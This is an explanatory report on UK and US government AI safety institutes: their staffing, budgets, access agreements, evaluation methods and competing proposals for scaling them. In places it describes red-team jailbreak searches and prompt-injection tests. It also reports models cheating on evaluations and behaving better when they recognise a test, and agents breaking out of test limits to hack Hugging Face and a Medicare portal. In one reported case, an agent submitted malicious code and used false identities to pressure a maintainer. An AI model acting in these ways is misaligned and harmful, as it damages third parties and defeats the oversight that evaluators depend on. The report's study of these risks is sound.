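# Government AI safety institutes: can they grow fast enough to meet the demands on them?

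## What AI safety institutes do, and how large they are

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced AI models for serious risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The best known are in Britain and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is part of the British science department. The American body (the US centre) is part of the Commerce Department and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since autumn 2026. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let these bodies examine new models, often before public release. The testers' work has grown as models have become more capable, and neither government has found it easy to add staff at the same pace.

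### How the institutes began

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

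Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute at the same summit, at Bletchley, but it had a weaker start. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) is a first-hand account by Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The Biden administration had already persuaded the leading developers to give the government voluntary access to their newest models before release, and it needed somebody to design and run the tests. Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich calls "couch change" from its existing budget. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join and cost the government nothing, because US law allows a university to lend an employee to a federal agency and keep paying the salary. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation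 in June 2025 and took its present name in autumn 2026.

Other governments followed. The New York Times lists institutes in Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and South Korea has one too. Australia opened its centre in 2026, a year after a senior member of the UK institute visited to meet government leaders. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain, many of which had British help. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network but, unlike the institutes, it enforces a law.

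### How an evaluation works

The institutes' central task is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. Testing begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. NIST (2026), the standards agency within the Commerce Department that houses the US centre, described its memoranda with developers in a March 2026 presentation. Under these agreements, the centre gets access to models before and after release, and it shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, because testers need to do things that those terms forbid, such as trying to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot. The New York Times reports that the UK institute's researchers do not learn how developers trained the models, so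 they have to infer a good deal from the models' behaviour.

Next the staff build tests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. A set of exam questions covers only a small part of this. For cyber security, the UK institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The US centre wanted to know how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. The attacker hides instructions in an email or a document, and the agent reads and follows them. According to NIST, the centre's engineers built a copy of Google's office software from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of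 realistic files.

Tests of this kind take specialist knowledge that a small body may not have. The US centre gets some of it through a taskforce it chairs, with members from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. Shared software also helps. The UK institute has a free framework for running evaluations, called Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use it, including the US centre.

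The institutes test models partly by hand and partly with automated tools. A New York Times reporter watched four members of the UK institute's red team, the group that attacks models to find their weak points, ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused. The team then used its own algorithm to send thousands of varied prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. The US centre has automated this search further. Its system tries many attacks, then keeps and varies the more successful ones, and it measures a model's security by the effort needed to break it. NIST works this way because fixed benchmarks often make a model look more robust than it is against an attacker who adapts.

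Testing a model's hacking ability is risky because the model has to try to hack something, so staff spend part of their time on containment. The AI Security Institute's blog lists an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation, and an October 2026 account of security changes to its test environments, in which the institute says that work remains.

The next step, interpreting the results, is probably the hardest to speed up. A minister can learn little from a success rate without a comparison. The UK institute compares models with skilled humans, as in the 20-hour network attack, and with their predecessors. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install.) Scores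 can be misleading. NIST has published research on agents that score too high because they cheat on standard evaluations. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs would not solve this last problem. If that is correct, a legal right to more information would help the institutes less than one might hope, and they would still need people who can design tests that a model does not recognise.

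The last step is the report, and the developer is usually among the first to get it. Xander Davies, who leads the UK red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the faults and then report back. The institute also works with Britain's security agencies and shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. It publishes some findings quickly, however. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published results six days later. It can also write directly to the head of government, as its directors did at the end of November 2026 when they published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The US centre passes its findings to national security agencies through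 the taskforce. It has stopped publishing its reports on models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and in August Congress began asking why.

None of these reports is a licence. Reich recalls that staff at the American institute always took care to say "we are not a safety certification agency". They tested for a narrow range of dangers and did not assess the ordinary uses of a model. Reich worried that a company might let the public believe the institute had certified its model as safe.

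### Access by consent

Everything described so far depends on the developer's consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that creating that power would take legislation. The institute also has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a release, however bad the results. The US centre is in the same position.

Reich thinks the original negotiation with companies was easy because the arrangement suits them. A developer whose model has been through government tests can say that it doesn't rely only on its own assessment, and the tests may help its legal defence if something later goes wrong. There is decent evidence that the arrangement suits companies. To Reich's knowledge, every company in the American arrangement had stayed in it through a change of administration, as of January 2025. In Britain, the science department,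 DSIT (2026), stated in its annual report that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

Government pressure can also end a company's cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the UK institute. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that the administration had dropped its request. The interruption lasted 17 days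 by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. That is long enough for a developer to release a model that the institute has never seen, and the UK institute had no legal means of shortening it.

In the United States, the pressure on developers comes more from the White House than from the centre. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 release. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. Requesting a restriction is legally different from approving a release, although the difference looks small when the request comes from the president's staff. The centre has neither power.

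In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the UK House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.

The EU AI Office has enforcement powers that the American and UK institutes lack. Reich contrasts the American institute with the Office's "traditional coercive force", and Rost classes the EU AI Act as comprehensive regulation and the UK institute as pre-deployment evaluation. Under the Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission acts through the Office. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or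 withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, the Act dates these enforcement powers from August 2026. Even the EU does not make developers wait for approval before they release a general-purpose model, but it can fine them for refusing to cooperate.

### Staff and money

The UK institute is much the larger of the two main bodies. The New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. DSIT's annual report, published in July, gives "over a 100 technical staff", as does the AI Security Institute's website. These counts do not quite match, because managers and policy officials would bring the total above the number of technical staff. The official count is safer to use, though it leaves those people out. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered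 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. By the time of the annual report, the institute had tested more than 30 models, or about one a month since its founding.

The US centre has no confirmed headcount. NIST's presentation describes the centre's programmes and partners but not the size of its staff, and the Associated Press calls the centre tiny. Its budget gives a rough idea of its size.

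The UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the US centre's, according to the Associated Press. It puts the American budget at $10 million, which implies some $80 million, or £60 million, a year for the UK institute. The New York Times compares £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for the UK institute with about $10 million for the US centre "this year", a ratio of 48 to 1. That comparison is less fair because the £360 million covers several years.

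HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. That would double its annual budget if spread over two years, or increase it by half if spread over four.

NIST lists the American centre as one of three separate parts of its AI work, though people often mistakenly credit the centre with all of it. The other two are a laboratory that develops measurement methods and standards, and an office that brings AI tools to NIST's own employees. The $10 million is for the centre alone.

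| Body | Item | Latest figure or position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Staff | Over 100 technical staff | July 2026 | DSIT |
| UK institute | Annual budget | About £60 million, worked out from the eight-to-one ratio | November 2026 | ABC News |
| UK institute | Multi-year total | £360 million | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| UK institute | New funding | £120 million | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
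| UK institute | Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | July 2026 | DSIT |
| UK institute | Legal powers | None to compel access | November 2026 | Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
| US centre | Staff | No confirmed count; "tiny" | November 2026 | ABC News |
| US centre | Annual budget | $10 million | November 2026 | ABC News |
| US centre | Parent department | Commerce Department, through NIST; officials also report informally to the White House | November 2026 | ABC News |
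| US centre | Legal powers | None; access by voluntary agreement | March 2025 | Reich |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers | Can demand information, evaluate, restrict or withdraw models, and fine | 2024 | EU AI Act |

The British institute's parent department may be changing. Onwurah addressed her letter to the AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade", but the institute's website still named the science department at the end of November.

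The UK institute spends somewhat under £600,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, about four times the £145,000 that The New York Times gives as the top salary below senior leadership. Much of the budget must therefore go on other things, such as computing, research grants and support staff. At the same spending per head, the US centre's $10 million would support about a dozen technical staff. If the centre spent it all on staff, at an assumed full cost of $250,000 each, it could employ 40 people but would have nothing left for computing. Loans like Reich's could raise that number. These are guesses based on a budget, not a headcount, but they make it unlikely that the centre's own money pays for a staff anywhere near the size of the British one.

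AI developers have far more money than the institutes. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, and five packages of $2 million would use up the US centre's whole annual budget. The Treasury announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but the full £200 million is more than three years of the UK institute's budget.

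## Four views on how the institutes can keep up

Nobody expects a government to match what AI companies spend, but people disagree about what most holds the institutes back. They give roughly four answers: too little money, government employment rules, too many tasks, and too little use of AI by staff. Much of the published argument is American, probably because the US centre has so few people for its workload.

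### Money first

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case for more money. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already asks the US centre to bring AI experts into government, build tests and standards, monitor new models at home and abroad, and share its findings. IFP estimated the staff and computing needed for each task, which came to $84 million a year. It puts the centre's present funding at about $15 million, counting the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.

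This argument only works if somebody in government has to do these tasks, and if money turns into capable staff without a long delay. To show that the work is needed, IFP points to the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. This is probably the best reason for putting money first, because an unprepared government has to improvise. IFP compares the full cost of preparing to that of one F-35 fighter jet, which is cheap by government standards.

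It is less certain that the centre could use the money to hire quickly. IFP budgets for salaries of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, or about $350,000 per employee with overheads. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, puts the centre's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees. This is a think tank's figure, but it roughly matches the number the appropriation would pay for at that cost. IFP also assumes that staff can build most tests once and run them for many years before a major update. That seems optimistic given how fast models improve, and the true cost would be higher if the assumption is wrong.

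Some officials share the view. The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that recruiting them for "tours of duty" takes resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill provides $20 million. He withdrew an amendment to raise that to $100 million because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

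If the money-first view is right, a large budget increase should produce more staff and more testing within a year or two, without any change to the hiring rules. Britain is about to try this with the Treasury's extra £120 million. If the institute still has little more than 100 technical staff at the end of 2028 and still tests about one model a month, it would be worth checking whether the money paid for deeper tests. If it didn't, something other than money was holding the institute back.

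### Build outside

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that a larger budget helps the Commerce Department less if it cannot spend the money on the people it needs. Federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Some also hold shares in private companies, which complicates government employment.

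The proposed remedy is a laboratory that the department would fund and a contractor would run, much as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could recruit and pay them more freely, though it would still struggle to match the companies' best offers. The more persuasive reason for it is that it could offer researchers freedom similar to a university's, in work that serves the country. Senior researchers in industry have limited opportunities to do basic research and publish it, and many have looked for university posts at drastically lower salaries.

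Non-profits and commercial testers could also do some of the work. Checking AI systems for customers or governments is called AI assurance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help a British assurance industry grow, for example by advising on what the government should require of the firms it hires. They accept that this goes beyond the institute's current remit and would need a political decision.

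Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, agrees that pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their shares put people off. But Mahmood would remove these obstacles inside government. Agency heads could each hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules and pay them above the usual scale. A reserve of technologists could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. If such exemptions worked well, there would be much less reason to build a separate laboratory.

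Britain is some evidence against the build-outside view. The UK institute built its technical staff within a government department, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. A defender of the view could reply that Britain's civil service was more flexible than the American one, or that the institute would have grown faster outside it.

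This view holds only if an outside laboratory can recruit people whom the centre could not, and can do so soon enough to matter. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to establish after they were announced. The argument would fail if the centre could fill its posts sooner through exemptions, or if the laboratory lost the same candidates to the same companies. Even with an outside laboratory, the government would need its own experts, because federal rules require the sponsoring department to know enough to evaluate the laboratory. Federal News Network's October commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise.

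### Choose less

An institute can also keep up by turning work down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the UK institute's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They think the institute should work where it adds something that others cannot, and should not, for instance, become a research funder or lead the government's own use of AI. The reasoning is that a small expert body's capacity is limited by the time of a few people with rare skills. A new task takes those people away from other work, at least until new colleagues have learned the job. Dropping a task frees them immediately, without new money or hiring.

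The American list of tasks shows why this appeals. Mahmood writes that the centre "has more missions than people", which is nearly true. The brief lists 15 tasks from the AI Action Plan and six from the Commerce Secretary's announcement of June 2025, ranging from testing models for biological risks to helping organise a hackathon. Some of the 21 tasks overlap, but the centre has only 20 to 30 employees, little more than one for each task.

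Recommending focus seems easier than saying what to drop. Mahmood asks Congress to give the centre a focused mission, then proposes four roles: technical help for agencies, a link between industry and government, analysis of where AI is heading, and technical standards. Example activities include supporting AI exports and opposing foreign regulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would put less emphasis on testing before release, but would add the work with assurance firms and research on how to verify what AI agents do.

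A narrow remit also gives politicians fewer contested subjects to interfere over, so staff spend less time defending their work. Mahmood, who fears that a future administration will use the centre for diversity programmes, wants Congress to forbid it.

The British government narrowed its institute's remit when it changed the name. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *AI Security Institute*, a written answer to Parliament, Baroness Lloyd (2025) said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems where people use them, while the institute studies the most serious emerging risks. A narrow remit therefore depends on other bodies to deal with everything else.

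Critics of the change wanted a broader institute. Kyle said its work "won't change", but his department said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, warned that this risked leaving a whole range of harms to people unaddressed. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that national security is an essential duty of any government, but said there was still a need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

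Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had a related complaint. It called for a stronger official effort against false information online after changes that included the institute's turn towards national security, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Full Fact (2025) argues that free speech is not absolute and that protecting people from serious online harm is equally important.

Supporters of a broad remit argue that a public body should address harms people already face, such as unfair automated decisions and false information, as well as possible disasters. Their case is strongest where existing regulators lack the technical staff to test a model themselves. If the government has gathered its best testers in one institute and told them not to work on bias, it may have nobody else who can examine it properly. Supporters of a narrow remit could answer that the institute can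 share its methods and software with regulators without taking over their work.

Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister in October, announced that the institute would "take a significant role" in shaping a common understanding of technical standards. If the choose-less view is right, adding tasks like this faster than staff should lead to fewer tests, shallower tests or later reports. The fear of overstretch will look exaggerated if the institute keeps up its pace and still publishes within days of a major release. The critics would have less to complain about if regulators began to test for bias as thoroughly as the institute could have.

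### Multiply staff with AI

The institutes' work grows because the models improve, but better models could also help the testers. Mahmood argues that government in general should get the same efficiency gains from AI as private companies do. IFP describes how evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An AI assistant could read those pages much faster, and if it did so reliably, 20 people could do the work of a considerably larger team.

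The institutes already automate some of their attacks on models, and the British government is investing in AI in a related field. In October, HM Treasury announced £60 million for a cyber defence programme that will use AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Unlike the other remedies, AI tools improve as the demands on the institutes grow. A tool's next version might work twice as fast, a gain no newly hired expert will make in a year. Institutes also have reason to start early, because gradual adoption lets staff learn where the tools fail, while an agency that adopts them during a crisis will be tempted to skip security checks.

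The first difficulty is getting the tools. Mahmood reports that procurement rules delay or end many federal AI projects, and that computers cleared for secret data are scarce. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work. Its chief data officer called this a "really huge" amount of computing power by the standards of the Pentagon's classified networks. Commercial data centres were using tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips.

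An AI safety institute must also decide whether it can trust an AI assistant's results. The assistant may come from the company whose model is being tested, and it may share that model's faults. A person then has to check its work, which uses up some of the time saved. If this view is right, the number of models tested per technical employee should rise each year without the tests becoming less thorough. If the number stays flat at an institute that has good tools and uses them widely, human judgement is still the bottleneck.

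### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

Most of these views are compatible. Mahmood asks for a budget of $50–100 million, hiring exemptions, a focused mission and faster use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists wants a larger centre to oversee its laboratory, and a foundation to bring in private money. IFP also supports the foundation. It sets aside money for outside contractors and keeps its staffing estimates low, because people outside government can do much of the research on tests.

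A small version of the laboratory would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the $26 million that IFP suggests for a limited version of the centre. If a tight budget means Congress will pay for only one of them, the choice should depend largely on whether money or hiring rules are the main obstacle.

Giving an institute more money can also conflict with narrowing its focus. IFP takes the list of tasks as given and works out the cost, although its limited centre would drop the hackathons and the joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In Britain, the Treasury's new £120 million is tied to testing models and developing technical standards. An institute that gets more tasks along with more money may be as stretched as before. Extra staff would ease but not end the dispute over bias and misinformation, because a large institute can attract political attacks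 as easily as a small one.

Much of the rest comes down to questions of fact:

- How fast is the work growing, and does it arrive steadily or in bursts? Steady growth calls for a larger permanent staff. Bursts make a reserve of outside experts, or strict priorities, more useful.
- Once an institute has money for a post, how long does it take to fill it, and how much of the delay comes from hiring rules or pay?
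- How many new experts can the existing staff train in a year? If the number is small, neither a bigger budget nor a hiring exemption will bring quick relief, and a new laboratory would have hardly anyone to do the training.
- Do extra tasks slow down the testing of models, or do they win political support that pays for more staff?
- How much expert time do AI tools save after somebody has checked their output?
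- Will developers and security agencies trust outside testers with unreleased models and secret information?

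## How demand has grown, and what happens when several controversies arrive at once

Neither the British nor the American government appears to publish how many requests its AI safety institute receives, so estimates of demand have to rely on the institutes' published work and the requests that become public.

### Measuring the load

The fullest record is the blog of the UK institute (AISI). The table shows the number of posts per year, with undated posts assigned to a year by their order on the page.

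| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 23 | 33 | 41 |
| Posts on tests of named models | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May) | No figure | More than 100 (July) |

Posts rose from about two a month in 2024 to about four a month in 2026, while the technical staff roughly tripled, so the institute published about a third fewer posts per technical employee. This drop is weak evidence of lower productivity, because a post may be an announcement or the result of a long study, and much of the institute's work goes privately to agencies and companies.

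The number of models tested is an even weaker measure of growth. DSIT's total of more than 30 averages about one a month, but a single total can't show whether the pace has changed. The work behind each test has almost certainly increased, though. Building the first sets of tests took "thousands of hours", according to the AI Security Institute's review of its first year, and tests become too easy as models improve. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for an AI agent to attack) that the institute had built. IFP's assumption that most tests will last for many years looks wrong, at least for cyber security.

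Each test also takes more effort to run properly. The institute found in 2026 that agents look more capable when testers give them more computing power, so a short run with little computing power can understate the danger. IFP notes that performance also depends increasingly on the software around a model, and testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so high scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

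The institute's findings also create follow-up work. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The institute must report each one to the developer and perhaps test again once the developer has tried to fix it.

Other organisations also want the institute's time. In the first half of 2026 it announced new or closer partnerships with Microsoft, the voice company ElevenLabs, the Australian institute and the German government. It also ran a pilot study on AI and office productivity with the British government's new Future of Work Unit. Some of these collaborations give the institute help or access, but they all need staff to manage them.

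No similar record exists for the US centre, which has stopped publishing its reports on models. One of the few public records of its recent testing is on the British institute's blog, where in July the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The government has given the US centre 21 official tasks, but the list doesn't show how many it has completed.

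### Mythos in April

The institute dealt well with the first big surprise of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and six days later the institute published its finding that the model was substantially better at offensive cyber work than any it had tested before.

Ministers led the public response. The institute supplied evidence, while other parts of government told businesses what to do about it. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, wrote separately to the Financial Times. techUK, the technology industry's trade association,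 reported the institute's finding alongside both letters in its notice *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed almost at once. The institute published its evaluation around the start of May and found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. It also published four other studies between 20 and 28 April. There is no public evidence that the two urgent evaluations delayed other work, but the four studies were probably close to finished before Mythos arrived, so any delay may have affected work that was not public.

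In the United States, the White House, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve led the response, and IFP does not mention the US centre playing any part in those first days. The British institute published long before the American agency for critical infrastructure got access.

### Agents that broke into real systems

The next surprises came from AI agents that attacked real organisations, in several cases during tests by their own developers. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

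The Australian government led the public response to the Medicare breach. No AI safety institute had a publicly known role in that response, although Australia had opened one that year. There is also no public sign that the US centre or the UK institute helped to contain the attack on Hugging Face. The institutes test models, and until the autumn neither of the two main ones seems to have had a clear role when an agent caused trouble elsewhere.

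The incidents soon led to a new task for the UK institute. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it would work with the NCSC and the government's digital and culture department on ways to respond to and contain agent incidents. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the government would also amend a cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that reporting would achieve little without better oversight of agents while they run, and pointed out that the Medicare breach took months to come to light.

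If reporting becomes compulsory, somebody with technical knowledge will have to read the reports and decide which are serious. The institute is an obvious candidate. Reports would arrive whenever something goes wrong, so the institute could not schedule this work in the way it can schedule a model test with a developer.

### The UK institute's own incident

On 28 July the institute discovered an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to the model announced in April.

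In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no real harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledges that several came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

The behaviour started on 25 July, but security staff didn't notice unusual data leaving a test system until three days later. Within an hour of noticing, the institute had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the institute had no system designed to watch that evaluation as it ran.

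One of the causes directly concerns the institute's capacity. Staff had given the agents open access to the internet so that the test would resemble a real attack. They had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models, but the institute said "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement was out of date within about seven months of December 2025, when the UK government reported that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

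The institute does not blame a shortage of staff, and a larger institute could have made the same mistake. Some task instructions were also wrong, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. Still, a busy team tends to put off reviewing old decisions and checking instructions, because on most days nothing goes wrong when it does.

The clean-up took much longer than the containment. The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August (according to Cyber Daily) and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Staff reviewed all 122 runs, notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and contacted other people the agents had targeted. They began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and arranging an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They also promised that, before the riskiest tests resumed, they would tighten internet controls, introduce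 live monitoring of test runs and reconsider how they design evaluations.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that these changes were in place and that most evaluation activity could resume, which implies that some tests still had to wait. Multiple teams had worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. The pause had lasted about nine weeks from the discovery. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had ignored its limits, so the incident was still taking up expert time almost three months after it happened.

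The institute's blog gives a rough idea of how much the pause slowed its work. Between the incident report and 28 September, the institute published one post, about a tool that saves computing power in evaluations. It had published at least six in July, and four in the same weeks of 2025, so summer holidays probably do not explain the drop. The pause may not explain the whole drop, because in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers.

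Demand from politicians was also growing. On 4 September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 September the chair of the business committee, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, had heard nothing definite for almost two months and had then been offered a date when MPs would be away. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the prime minister also faced questions in the Commons about a model that Anthropic had withheld from the institute.

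In a speech on 22 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute will play a key role in this work. Six days after the speech, AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

The incident may be unrelated to the committee's long wait. The committee had asked before the summer break, and arranging a meeting didn't require the engineers rebuilding the test systems. The directors' limited time is a more likely cause. They have to answer Parliament, decide how much risk a test may carry, deal with companies and advise ministers, and an institute cannot easily hand those jobs to new staff.

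### The last days of November

By late November, pressure was coming from several directions at once. A cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted it. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. At the start of December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI models had changed the risks for all organisations.

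The NCSC was the main point of contact for these attacks, and the institute had no publicly known role in responding to the attack on the ministry. The surge could still affect the institute, because the NCSC had helped secure the institute's test systems only two months earlier. If the attacks had come in August, the NCSC might have had fewer people to lend, and the pause could have lasted longer.

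The institute's role that week was to advise the prime minister. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, did so in a four-page letter dated 29 November, which the government published the next day. Burnham read two passages to the committee, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were highly uncertain about that too.

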